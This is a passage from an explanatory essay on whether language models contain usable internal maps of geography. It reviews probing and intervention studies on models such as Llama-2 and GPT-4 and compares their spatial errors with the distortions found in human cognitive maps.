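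| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R² for coordinates, as Barenholtz emphasises, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² squares the errors, so a few very large ones can outweigh smaller errors on most places. The median is more informative for distance questions, and both language models have much lower median errors than the entity vectors. The entity vectors also had some advantage because they come with the identity of each place, which a language model has to work out from the name, and because they were computed from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places.

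The last column shows how well the probe orders places within the same country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlated what remained. A perfect map would score 1, and a probe that recovered only the country would score 0. Llama-2-7B's scores of 0.36 and 0.24 are the best in the table, but they are low. When Barenholtz replaced each of the model's predictions with the average prediction for the place's actual country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The probe's accuracy therefore comes mostly from identifying the right country.

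He also ran a harder version of the test, leaving whole continents out of the training data instead of countries, and every method failed. Llama-2-7B's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so its predictions were worse than predicting the average for every place. When Oceania was left out, the median error there was 54 degrees of latitude and 148 degrees of longitude. If the longitude errors were towards the west, which seems likely, an error that large would put Sydney at about the longitude of Paris. A probe that relied on shared vocabulary might well place Sydney that close to Britain, because it is an English-speaking city whose newspapers use British spelling.

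This test is severe, though, because a probe trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes far outside its training range and treat longitude as a straight line. Even a model with a good internal map could fail, because the probe has to learn how to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees. Repeating the test with the three globe coordinates would be fairer, but Barenholtz did not do this.

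He says that his results do not show that language models lack internal models of the world. Llama-2's advantage might come from a richer record of word associations or from something more like a map, and his comparison can't fully separate the two. He claims that accurate decoding, even for places the probe hasn't seen, isn't enough to establish that a model has a map. The evidence supports that claim. It also weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast between superficial statistics and grounded representations, since fixed word statistics produce a good part of the result they took as evidence for grounded representations.

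### What the decoded positions could be used for

Suppose a model answered distance questions by using the positions that a probe can decode, and each position was wrong by 758 km, the median for Llama-2-7B. If the errors point in the worst possible directions, they add up, and the distance is wrong by 1,516 km. The effect of this depends on the length of the journey:

| Places | True distance | Possible range with both positions 758 km off |
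|---|---|---|
| London and Tokyo | 9,560 km | about 8,040 to 11,080 km |
| London and Rome | 1,434 km | 0 to about 2,950 km |
| Two towns 100 km apart | 100 km | 0 to about 1,620 km |

The distance from London to Tokyo would be off by at most 16%, and by less for most combinations of errors. The distance from London to Rome could be almost anything up to double the true figure.

For neighbouring towns, the worst case is too pessimistic. If the probe puts both near the centre of their country, the errors are similar and largely cancel, so the model could correctly classify the towns as close together. It couldn't determine which is nearer to a third town 80 km away, because that depends on the order of places within the country, which even the best probe in the comparison recovered poorly.

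Decoded maps are even less accurate within cities. Gurnee and Tegmark got an R² of 0.36 for New York City. When they held out one borough at a time, the largest model's error was 0.433, not much better than the 0.5 of random predictions.

More recent models may not have solved this. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied three newer open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They grouped points in Los Angeles by the similarity of the models' activations and plotted the groups on a map. Before any extra training, the groups were scattered almost at random. After the researchers trained the models on location descriptions from Airbnb listings, with each position supplied in a suitable numerical form, the groups formed connected areas. The models can therefore learn such a layout. But the points were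 the locations of ordinary rental properties, so the test doesn't show whether the models could place famous landmarks before the extra training.

A model that relied on a map like these would tend to get long distances roughly right and fail on short ones. Davis proposed checking a separate question, whether any model's answers follow its decoded positions.

### What a probe can miss

A probe applied to Llama-2-7B located places with a median error of 758 km, but the model may represent places more precisely than that. The probe uses a single set of weights for the whole world. Most of the variation in its training data is between countries, so fitting the data well depends mainly on placing countries correctly.

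Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States suggest how much this matters. They trained separate probes on 29,997 American places, and for Llama-2-7B the R² was 0.80. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89 between true and predicted coordinates, far above the 0.36 and 0.24 that the world probe achieved within countries. These correlations aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of places and the within-country ones cover every country. The American probe could also owe some of its accuracy to information about which state a place is in, as the world probe does to information about the country. But when Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole states, Llama-2-7B's error rose only from 0.144 to 0.192, compared with a rise from 0.071 to 0.170 when they left out whole countries.

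An analysis in Barenholtz's appendix supports the same conclusion. He removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear method could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. As expected, the new probe could no longer predict where in the world a place was. But on the same places, correlations within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original activations had therefore contained this finer information, but the original probe had not used it well.

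He then removed what the static word vectors could predict beyond the country. The correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so a linear method can't recover all of the order within countries from the averaged word vectors. The remaining correlations are better evidence for a map than the original R² of 0.88, because a model that stored only each place's country couldn't produce them. They aren't conclusive, since the more accurate entity vectors, or a record of each place's province, might account for some of what remains.

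Models can also write coordinates far more precisely than any of these probes could decode them, as GPT-4o did for the column in Innsbruck. Nobody has probed GPT-4o this way, and it may have memorised the column's coordinates as a string of digits, without connecting them to the positions of other places. Still, it produced an accurate position without tools, so a large probe error does not prove that a model lacks one.

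Probes can also overstate how well a model represents geography. A probe learns from labeled examples how to turn activations into coordinates, and it may combine pieces of information that the model itself never combines. A low error therefore shows that someone with the activations and a list of true coordinates could draw a good map, but the model may have no mechanism that does what the probe does.

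## Experiments on whether an internal map is used

Gurnee and Tegmark's probe put some cities in the Atlantic, and Ernest Davis's bet about those cities depends on a test of whether a model uses its internal map. In the email that Marcus published, Davis suggested asking the model how far one of them is from a city that the probe had placed correctly. If the model calculates distances from the positions that the probe reads, its answer should be wrong by a predictable amount.

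As a hypothetical example, a model that sees only the name "Boston" might represent a mixture of the city in Massachusetts and the town in eastern England. A probe might then place Boston between the two, at 47.7° north and 35.5° west.

| Distance from Boston to | True distance | Distance from the decoded position |
|---|---|---|
| London | 5,260 km | 2,560 km |
| Chicago | 1,370 km | 4,090 km |

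A model that used this position would halve the distance to London and triple the distance to Chicago. Few other mistakes would do both. Scoring the test therefore requires comparing the answers with the decoded map, not with an atlas. Answers of 2,560 km for London and 4,090 km for Chicago would be badly wrong, but strong evidence that the model has a map and uses it.

If the model gave the correct distances instead, Davis would count this as evidence that it doesn't use the map, and he wrote that anyone who disagreed would have to explain why. One reasonable explanation is that the probe may have misread the model. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe read the activations for a place name alone, whereas a question about the distance from Boston to Chicago makes it fairly clear which Boston the user means. The model could then use a better position than the one the probe found. Researchers can check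 this by applying the probe to activations recorded while the model answers the question. They should also choose obscure cities, to rule out memorised distances.

Marcus made the test part of a broader reply to Gurnee and Tegmark, in which he too argued that their map could simply reflect which words occur together. He cited the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who joked that by their reasoning Google Search must have a model of physics, since the number of search results correlates with physical reality. Marcus wants a world model to support reliable answers to new questions. He guessed, for instance, that if someone paused a chess game with ChatGPT after 37 moves, it couldn't reliably say how many white bishops were left. He is right that a correlation doesn't establish that the language model uses the map, but it doesn't rule that out.

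### Moving a city inside a model

Davis's test depends on errors that a decoded map already contains. Researchers can also create an error by changing the activations for Tokyo until the probe outputs the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A model that uses this position should then say that Tokyo is about 19,400 km from Seoul instead of 1,150 km. Because the researchers caused the error, a misleading pattern in the training text can't have distorted both the decoded position and the answer.

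In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) made this kind of change and measured whether a model could name a city's country. They did not measure whether its distances changed. Their models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, had fewer than 2 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2023.

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from a language model's last-layer activations, then altered the activations in an earlier layer. Moving them towards the city's true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random changes had no effect. When the researchers moved the activations for Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for South American countries rose and its scores for Asian countries fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

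In another test, GPT-Neo itself completed sentences that say which country a city is in. Moving the activations towards the city's true position raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was so small because GPT-Neo was already close to its best. But if a fall of 50 points took accuracy nearly to zero, the model must have started at about 50%. Correcting the positions therefore fixed almost none of its wrong answers, so inaccurate positions probably did not cause them.

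The large fall is weaker evidence than it looks. A correction stops once the probe reads the right coordinates, but pushing in the opposite direction can move activations far outside their normal range, where a network may fail regardless of what they represent. Chen and colleagues tried random changes in the classifier experiment but describe no such control for GPT-Neo's own predictions.

Naming a country also doesn't require a map. Barenholtz showed for Llama-2 that a probe for latitude and longitude can get most of its accuracy from information about which country a place is in. Changing activations along such a probe's directions could therefore alter the model's record of the country directly. Distances between towns in the same country would be a better test, since they can't be worked out from the country alone.

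### When a resemblance counts as a map

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets out what such experiments need to show. Like many philosophers of mind, he starts from the idea that an internal structure can represent a thing by mirroring the relations among that thing's parts. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, and according to some theories, rats use this pattern to plan routes.

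But mirroring alone is too common to count as representation. Williams borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which differences in the colour of a person's neurons happen to match some pattern in their surroundings. Nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the colours don't represent that pattern. In another example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those differences in activity, the match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

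Williams therefore requires that a system exploit the correspondence. Its later processing must respond to the internal relations, and the match between those relations and the world must help explain why the system succeeds at its task.

He cites a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as evidence that some language models meet the first requirement. When a model was about to answer "Poland", adding one list of numbers to its activations made it answer "Warsaw", and adding the same list turned "China" into "Beijing". The change had no effect in 37% of cases, and it concerned capitals rather than distances. Still, it suggests a model can use a consistent relation between activations to produce its answers.

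Williams thinks that what counts as success for a model depends on how developers trained it. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it produces a probable continuation, even a false one. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard the news, "Warsaw" would still be the most probable way to complete "The capital of Poland is", so the model would succeed by producing it. If developers then train the model on human ratings of its answers, truth becomes part of the task.

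Williams objects that Chen and colleagues compared their models' answers with the facts, even though neither model was trained on human ratings. This probably made little difference, because the most probable country for a well-known city is usually the right one.

His more serious objection is that Chen and colleagues tested only the match with real geography, while the models may have used a match with the statistics of place names in text. He proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit either pattern more closely and comparing the effects on its performance. The two patterns overlap, as Karkada and colleagues explain in their work on word statistics, so the comparison needs cases where they differ. Williams suggests pairs such as Nigeria and Lagos, which may appear together in text more often than Nigeria and its capital, Abuja. For distance, the comparison could use London and New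 York, which writers presumably mention together far more often than their distance would predict.

### Positions in the middle layers

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, looked for positions that a model has to work out from the prompt. They tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks: combining relations such as "A is left of B", tracking which way someone faces after several turns, and calculating where an object ends up after a series of moves, reflections and rotations. Each task had 200 multiple-choice test questions in each of three languages. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out a chain of thought.

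The table shows the English results for the instruction-tuned models and how well a linear probe predicted the relevant position or direction from the best layer.

| Task | Qwen accuracy | Qwen probe R² | Llama accuracy | Llama probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining relations | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Tracking direction | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Final position | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

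(An and colleagues' text gives a peak R² of about 0.25 for Qwen on final positions, which conflicts with the 0.40 in their own table.)

The probes found positions equally well in both models, although Llama answered almost nothing correctly. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test should score well above 4%, so Llama probably failed to give its answers in the required form. If so, its low scores are only weak evidence that it had a map and didn't use it.

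In Qwen, the probes worked best in the middle layers and much less well in the last ones. An and colleagues conclude that the model builds spatial information but only weakly integrates it into its final answer. Another possible explanation is that the model uses the coordinates to work out an answer, such as option C, and then discards them. The drop in the last layers therefore doesn't by itself show that the model ignored the positions.

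The interventions are better evidence. When An and colleagues replaced activations in the middle layers with ones that corresponded to a different position, the model's answers to the final-position task shifted towards that position. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18. This comes closer to Davis's test than Chen and colleagues' experiments did, because both the intervention and the answer concerned a position. However, the replacement activations may also carry other information, including a partly calculated answer.

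They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on final positions and 29% on direction, whereas removing non-spatial features made almost no difference. The figure for direction is hard to interpret because accuracy on that task was close to chance and the probes found no direction in the activations to remove. Removing the features may only have changed which way the model guessed.

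Different tasks shared only 12% to 18% of their spatial features. We would expect far more overlap if the model used one map for every spatial question. This supports Marcus's complaint about inflexibility, at least for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that have to answer immediately.

### A grid learned from the prompt

Models can also learn a new layout from the prompt and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "inert" in a given context if an observer can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response. Their experiments place unrelated words on a grid that the model never sees. A smaller, invented version might look like this:

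```
lamp  fish  coin
rope  moon  salt
door  leaf  king
```

The model receives a long walk through the grid, such as "lamp fish moon rope door leaf king salt coin", in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. As the walk continues, the activations for the words gradually take on the shape of the grid. Lepori and colleagues measured this partly by checking whether words more steps apart in the grid also have activations that are farther apart. They found this structure in four open-weight models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and one called OLMo 2.

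They then gave the models pairs of words that follow a rule. In the grid above, "lamp → door" and "fish → leaf" both go two steps down, so "coin" should lead to "king". The words in each pair never appear next to each other in the walk, and their ordinary meanings don't help. The models got about 40% of these questions right on 4 × 4 grids and did worse in most other settings.

When the researchers listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grids. The models could therefore often work out the rule, but they had difficulty applying it to a layout they had only picked up from the walk. In the example pairs, the activations for the words reflected the grid less accurately than they had during the walk, so the layout may not have been fully available when the models needed it.

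A simpler test gave a similar result. Models could usually continue the walk with a valid word when they had to do so immediately. But they struggled when the walk ended in the user's message and they had to continue it in a separate reply, even though the grid was just as easy to detect in their activations.

These are good examples of a detectable map that doesn't produce correct answers, but they don't prove that the models had a map in any stronger sense. Neighbouring words in the grid are also neighbours in the walk, so their activations may become similar simply because a transformer mixes in information from nearby words. The state-of-the-art reasoning models that Lepori and colleagues tested had some success, but none was reliable, which suggests that writing out the steps partly solves the problem.

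### New cities in the Atlantic

If a system has a single map, adding a city to it should let the system answer every kind of question about that city. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this on small transformers trained only on geometry. The training data covered 5,075 real cities, each identified by a number, and seven tasks, including distances, angles, compass directions and whether two lines cross. The data included no coordinates, but the activations of a network that learned all seven tasks formed a recognisable map of the world.

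Park then placed 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and continued training the network, introducing the cities through only one of the seven tasks. When that task was about angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks to a significant extent. When it was about distances, the network could use them only for distances.

The distances contained enough information to locate the new cities, because a place's distances from three known cities normally fix its position. But the network learned to answer distance questions about the new cities without placing them where it could use them for other tasks. Correct distances therefore don't show that a network has put a city on the map it uses for other questions.

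*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports a more favourable result for GPT-3.5. The researchers trained the model on distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City" followed by five digits. Each of these names stood for a famous city, such as Paris, Tokyo or Lagos, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km from it. They then asked the model which country and city the place was in and what people ate there. They conclude that language models can infer such hidden facts from scattered training examples and state them.

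To recognise Paris from its distances to other cities, a model has to combine those distances with something it already knows. That could be a map or a set of remembered distances from Paris. The model was also less accurate when asked about cities less than 2,000 km away, perhaps because it had trouble giving distances shorter than any in its new training data. A model that had placed the unknown city on an accurate map should not have had this problem.

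An important difference between the two experiments is that GPT-3.5 could match each unknown place to a city it already knew, while Park's network had to add made-up cities to what it had already learned.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

The experiments described so far tested whether a map that researchers can detect in a model affects its answers. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether models that give excellent answers have a coherent map. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route was a series of compass directions through a network of 4,580 intersections.

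One model was trained on shortest routes, another on routes varied to mimic traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. Given a new start and destination, the models produced a legal route 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-route model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

To test for a map, Vafa and colleagues compared what a model allows after different routes. Their two measures are easiest to see on a small invented street plan:

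```
A --- B --- C
|     |
D --- E --- F
```

*Compression* measures whether a model treats a place the same way regardless of the route taken to it. From A, one can reach E by going east and then south, or south and then east. The legal ways to continue from E are the same after either route. If the model allows a turn east after one route but not the other, it is treating E as two different places.

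*Distinction* measures whether a model can tell different places apart. The only legal move from either C or F is west, so testing only the next turn can't distinguish them. But going west then south is legal from C and not from F. A model with an accurate map should allow that route from C and reject it from F.

The table gives the results for the three taxi models. In the detour test, the researchers overrode the model at 10% of turns on average, choosing the legal direction to which the model assigned the lowest probability. They made sure it could still reach the destination.

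| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded by a probe | Same place treated alike | Real differences recognised | Routes completed with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Varied | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | at least 99% |

The shortest-route model nearly always chose a legal turn, and a probe could usually tell which intersection it had reached. But it treated two routes to the same place alike only 10% of the time. When the researchers overrode 1% of turns, the share of routes it completed fell from 99% to 66%.

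Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the models' routes implied. Their method started from the real streets and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes, at the random-walk model's error rate. These routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors can't explain the result.

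But a coherent map and robust directions don't always go together. The random-walk model's map also contained impossible streets, and the model treated the same place consistently only half the time, but it still completed 93% of its routes when the researchers overrode half its turns. The shortest-route model may have failed partly because it had never seen a driver go the wrong way. Its low score for recognising differences may have a similar cause, because a model scores well on that measure only if it allows every legal continuation, including pointless ones that never occur on a shortest route. The compression measure is fairer to this model, since two drivers at the same intersection with the same destination should take the same shortest route.

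Language models showed a similar gap on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike in only 21% of cases.

The taxi models' scores of 96% to 99% are weak evidence of a coherent map, because the questions resembled the training data. Likewise, a wrong answer about distance doesn't prove that a model has no map. Detours are more informative because they make a model start from places that its usual routes might never have reached.

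### Learning only what the next step needs

The gap may exist because predicting the next step doesn't require a complete map. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks a little new training and observing how they generalised. In the simplest case, a network had learned to predict moves along a line of up to five positions. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to position 2.

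The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network to predict the labels from a few examples. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that generalises by position should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. For five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, even though its predicted moves were always legal. It scored 0.68 for distinguishing between different positions. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

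Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to group together positions that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Similarly, C and F on the small street plan both allow only a move west, so a network doesn't have to distinguish between them until the move after that.

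In their best-known experiment, a transformer learned to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. When they looked for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different and meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems, and never Newton's law. This may be partly because the force depends on a planet's mass, which has very little effect on its own orbit and is therefore hard to infer from its positions. The system they used for comparison recovered the law, but it had received the masses directly.

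These experiments show how a network generalises after further training, which isn't quite the same as showing what it uses in its original task. The networks were also trained on much narrower data than language models, whose training text includes distances, directions, routes and tables of coordinates. That variety may help, since Park found that networks trained on two or three geometric tasks developed more similar internal maps than networks trained on one, even when the networks shared no tasks.

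## People with mental maps also misjudge distance

People's knowledge of places contains impossibilities, just as the taxi models' routes implied a map of Manhattan in which some streets ran over others. Such errors can look like good evidence that the models had no proper map, but people make errors about places too. Suppose a student wrongly says that Rome is farther south than Philadelphia. If this kind of mistake shows that a language model has no usable map, it should show the same about the student. Most people would say the student clearly has a mental map of the world, which is a reason to doubt the argument about the model.

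### Cities in the wrong place

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, Stevens and Coupe (1978) asked people to draw from memory the direction from one American city to another, on a circle with north at the top. Most people drew Reno, Nevada, to the northeast of San Diego, California. Reno is actually to the northwest, because the Californian coast slants so far east as it runs south.

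Stevens and Coupe suggested that people store the relation between two places directly only if both lie in the same state or other unit. For other pairs, they work it out from the larger units:

1. San Diego is in California, and Reno is in Nevada.
2. Nevada is east of California.
3. So Reno is east of San Diego.

The second step is true of the states as wholes but not of every pair of points in them. The psychologist Barbara Tversky notes in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (1992) that people made the same kind of mistake on artificial maps they had just learned, so they can't have been repeating something they had heard about those places.

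In the earlier *Distortions in Memory for Maps* (1981), Tversky gave Stanford students the same task with cities on different continents. She predicted that people remember neighbouring continents as more neatly lined up than they are, an effect she called alignment. Between 51 and 134 students judged each pair below.

| Cities | True relation | Students who reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia and Rome | Rome is farther north | 78% |
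| Chicago and Monaco | Monaco is farther north | 64% |
| Washington and Madrid | Madrid is farther north | 47% |
| New York and Santiago | Santiago is farther east | 80% |
| Miami and Lima | Lima is farther east | 86% |

Tversky also found that people straighten tilted shapes in memory, which she called rotation. San Francisco Bay runs from northwest to southeast, but students treated it as running north to south, and 72% of them put Berkeley east of Palo Alto when it is to the west. When 45 students sketched the streets around Stanford, all of them drew the road to the university's main entrance meeting another road at a right angle, though the real angle is about 60 degrees. These students presumably had no trouble getting to campus, so a distorted mental map can still be usable.

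### Distances that depend on the starting point

Sadalla, Burroughs and Staplin (1980) used students' ratings to pick out the landmarks on the Arizona State University campus, then asked students to estimate distances between landmarks and ordinary buildings. According to Tversky, students judged an ordinary building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to the building. A later study, *Symmetry and Asymmetry of Human Spatial Memory*, often found this asymmetry between landmarks and their neighbours, but typically not between other pairs of places.

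*Spatial Memory and Spatial Judgment* attributes the asymmetry to the scale that each place brings to mind. A landmark makes people think of a larger area, so a given distance from it seems shorter. By this account, someone could store one position for each building and still give two different distances between the same two buildings, because the difference arises when they turn the positions into an estimate.

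A language model that gives one distance from A to B and another from B to A may therefore still have a map. Tversky thinks people asked for both estimates at once would probably make them match, so a tester should ask a model for the two distances in separate conversations.

### Whether people have a map at all

Other experiments support the idea that people store places by region. British participants were quicker to judge which of two cities was farther north when the cities were in different countries, even if they were closer together than cities in the same country. Hirtle and Jonides found that people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, underestimated distances between landmarks they grouped together, such as two university buildings, compared with distances between landmarks in different groups.

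In *Reasoning About Geography* (2000), Friedman and Brown went further and called the idea of a mental map misleading. They asked 60 students at the University of Alberta to estimate the latitudes of 68 cities in North America, Europe and North Africa. The students roughly knew the cities' north-to-south order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 on each side of the Atlantic. But their estimates were off by an average of 8.5 degrees in North America and 11.8 degrees in Europe and North Africa, or about 940 and 1,310 km. The positions that Barenholtz decoded from Llama-2-7B had a median error of 758 km. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it is a median and covers different places, and students rarely have to think in degrees of latitude. Even so, the students' errors were much larger than they would have been if they were reading a good map.

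Students also misplaced cities in groups. They put Rome, Milan, Athens and other southern European cities much too far south, but grouped Nice and Marseille with Paris. As a result, their average estimate put Nice north of Milan, although Milan is farther north. Shifting all of Europe south on a mental map would not produce this error.

Friedman and Brown argue that people mostly reason from general knowledge. Without using a mental map, someone could plausibly reason that Greece is warm and that warm countries are near the equator, and so put Athens at 15° north. Its latitude is actually 38°.

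Tversky ends both of her papers by suggesting that people's cognitive maps "may be impossible figures", because the separate things a person knows about a place may not fit together in any one drawing.

Defenders of language models therefore can't assume that people have a single map of the world. But these findings are a bigger problem for the critics. If a world model has to be one coherent map, the findings suggest that most people have no world model of large-scale geography and manage well enough without one. If a world model can be partial, distorted and pieced together from several kinds of knowledge, errors like these don't show that a language model lacks one.

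### Giving language models the same questions

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama-2 model for the direction from one city to another in 14 pairs, ten times each. In seven pairs, the direction differs from what the positions of the cities' states, countries or continents suggest. GPT-4 answered 33% of the questions about these pairs correctly and 86% of the others. The gap was wider for GPT-3.5 (16% and 86%) and Llama-2 (7% and 89%).

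The table shows how many of the ten answers to each misleading question were correct.

| Question | Correct answer | Usual wrong answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington to Philadelphia | Northeast | Northwest | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| San Diego to Reno | Northwest | Northeast | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | Northeast | Northwest | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | Southeast | Northeast | 3 | 1 | 0 |
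| Portland, Oregon, to Toronto | Southeast | Northeast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monaco to Chicago | Southwest | Northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome to Philadelphia | Southwest | Northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in the last three rows are less damning than they look. Fulman and colleagues took the correct answers from latitude and longitude, but the shortest route over a globe doesn't follow a constant compass direction. The shortest flight from Rome to Philadelphia starts out northwest, at about 301°. The usual wrong answers to the Monaco and Portland questions are also correct as starting directions. Asking for the direction from Philadelphia to Rome would avoid the problem, because northeast is correct by both methods.

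Without these three questions, GPT-4 got 23 of 40 answers right, GPT-3.5 got 11 and Llama-2 got five. All three models still did much worse on the rest than on the ordinary questions, so the effect of misleading regions doesn't depend on the disputed answers.

In all seven rows, the usual wrong answer is the one someone would get by reasoning from the larger regions. Fulman and colleagues think that models pick up such errors from text in which people make or simplify them, or by following associations between concepts. They also write that human errors come from mental maps, "which LLMs do not possess", but they did not test whether LLMs have such maps. A model that stored cities by region and then reasoned as Stevens and Coupe describe would make the same mistakes.

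One of GPT-4's errors is hard to explain as a copy of a human one. Quito is southwest of New York, but GPT-4 never gave that answer, and its usual wrong answer was southeast. Reasoning from the continents would produce this error, because South America lies mostly to the east of North America. Tversky's students made the opposite mistake and put South American cities too far west. Fulman and colleagues had classed the Quito question as ordinary, and GPT-4 got all the other ordinary questions right every time.

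A fairer test of whether models copy these errors from their training text would use invented countries and cities, described in the prompt. If a model still made region-based errors about them, it could not have copied those particular errors.

The prompt also told models to give "just the direction, nothing else", so they could not write out their reasoning first. GPT-4 could write the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto but still got the direction wrong, so it had the facts for that question and did not use them. The later GPT-4.1 did better on similar questions in GPSBench, even without coordinates.

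The meaning of "near" depends on the scale of the conversation. A café 5 km away may be far for lunch, while a town 50 km away is near on a map of Europe. *Metric Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models could not adjust "near" and "far" to the scale implied by reference points in the prompt. If the explanation of the landmark effect is right, people do adjust, so much that it distorts their distance estimates. The models differ from people in this respect, but their failure concerns the meaning of a word in context, and a model could make this mistake even if it knew the exact distance in kilometres.

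### A five-year-old and GPT-3

Marcus accepted that GPT-3 answered more questions correctly than GPT-2, but thought it still lacked "cognitive models of the world". Scott Alexander replied in 2022, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that human world models are only approximate too. In his view, people have messy habits of thought that come close to formal reasoning when they work well.

Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT. She got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and Alexander asked whether she could model the world. He also expected larger models to make fewer such mistakes, though he gave a chance of close to 50% that world models simply grow out of pattern-matching.

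The comparison involved one child, and the questions tested practical reasoning in general, not distance. But one child is enough to show that a score of 73% is compatible with having a world model, because she can obviously find her way around her home and still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The mistake made by the adults who chose to walk to the car wash is also compatible with having one.

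This doesn't show that GPT-3 had a world model. We credit the child with competence despite her poor performance because we have other evidence, such as seeing her fetch a toy from another room. With a language model, that evidence has to come from other sources, such as interventions on its activations.

### Can people correct their errors?

The models that Fulman and colleagues tested made errors that followed a clear pattern, as human errors do, so critics can't use the presence of a pattern to distinguish people from these models. They can still argue that human mistakes are different because people can correct them by looking at a map or thinking again.

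Tversky reported in 1981 that students straightened and lined up shapes more when working from memory than when they could see the originals. The students studied four drawings of meaningless shapes for 15 seconds each, then tried to reproduce the shapes' positions by sticking cut-outs into empty frames. A score of −4 meant that a student had straightened or lined up the shapes in every frame, and 0 meant no overall distortion. Students working from memory averaged −1.96, while those who could look at the drawings as they worked averaged −0.62, about a third as much.

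Warning people did not help. One group heard exactly which errors to avoid before studying the drawings, and it averaged −1.97, compared with −2.05 for a group that saw the same drawings without a warning. Tversky did not ask students to reconsider answers they had already given, so reconsidering might still have helped. But the evidence for the critics' claim is much stronger for looking at a map than for making more effort, and language models also improve when they have an explicit map. GPT-4.1 corrected its remaining region-based errors in GPSBench when it received coordinates.

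Drawing a whole map helped people slightly as well. After studying artificial maps with four cities each, students made smaller errors when they sketched the map (−1.08 on a similar scale) than when they judged directions one pair at a time (−1.46). Tversky suggests that sketching forces people to consider all the cities at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have benefited in the same way when it drew a grid before comparing distances.

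The critics have a better point about learning from corrections. Someone who looks up Rome in an atlas may remember its position next week, while reading the coordinates in a prompt doesn't change a language model's parameters. Friedman and Brown gave people the correct latitudes of a few cities and found that learning about one region could affect their estimates for another. People can use a new fact to revise related beliefs, which is much of what Marcus means by an updatable model. A language model can do this only within a conversation at best, unless someone trains it further or gives it a way to store what it has learned.

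### What a distorted map would look like

Wrong answers alone can't show whether someone has a distorted map or misreads an accurate one. Tversky acknowledges that this is hard to determine even in people, and she uses "cognitive map" for both the stored knowledge and the reasoning applied to it. But different kinds of stored knowledge should produce different patterns of errors.

| Test | One distorted map | Facts about regions | Remembered phrases, no map |
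|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how far a misplaced city is from many others | The errors all fit one wrong position | The errors fit the position of its region | The errors fit no single position |
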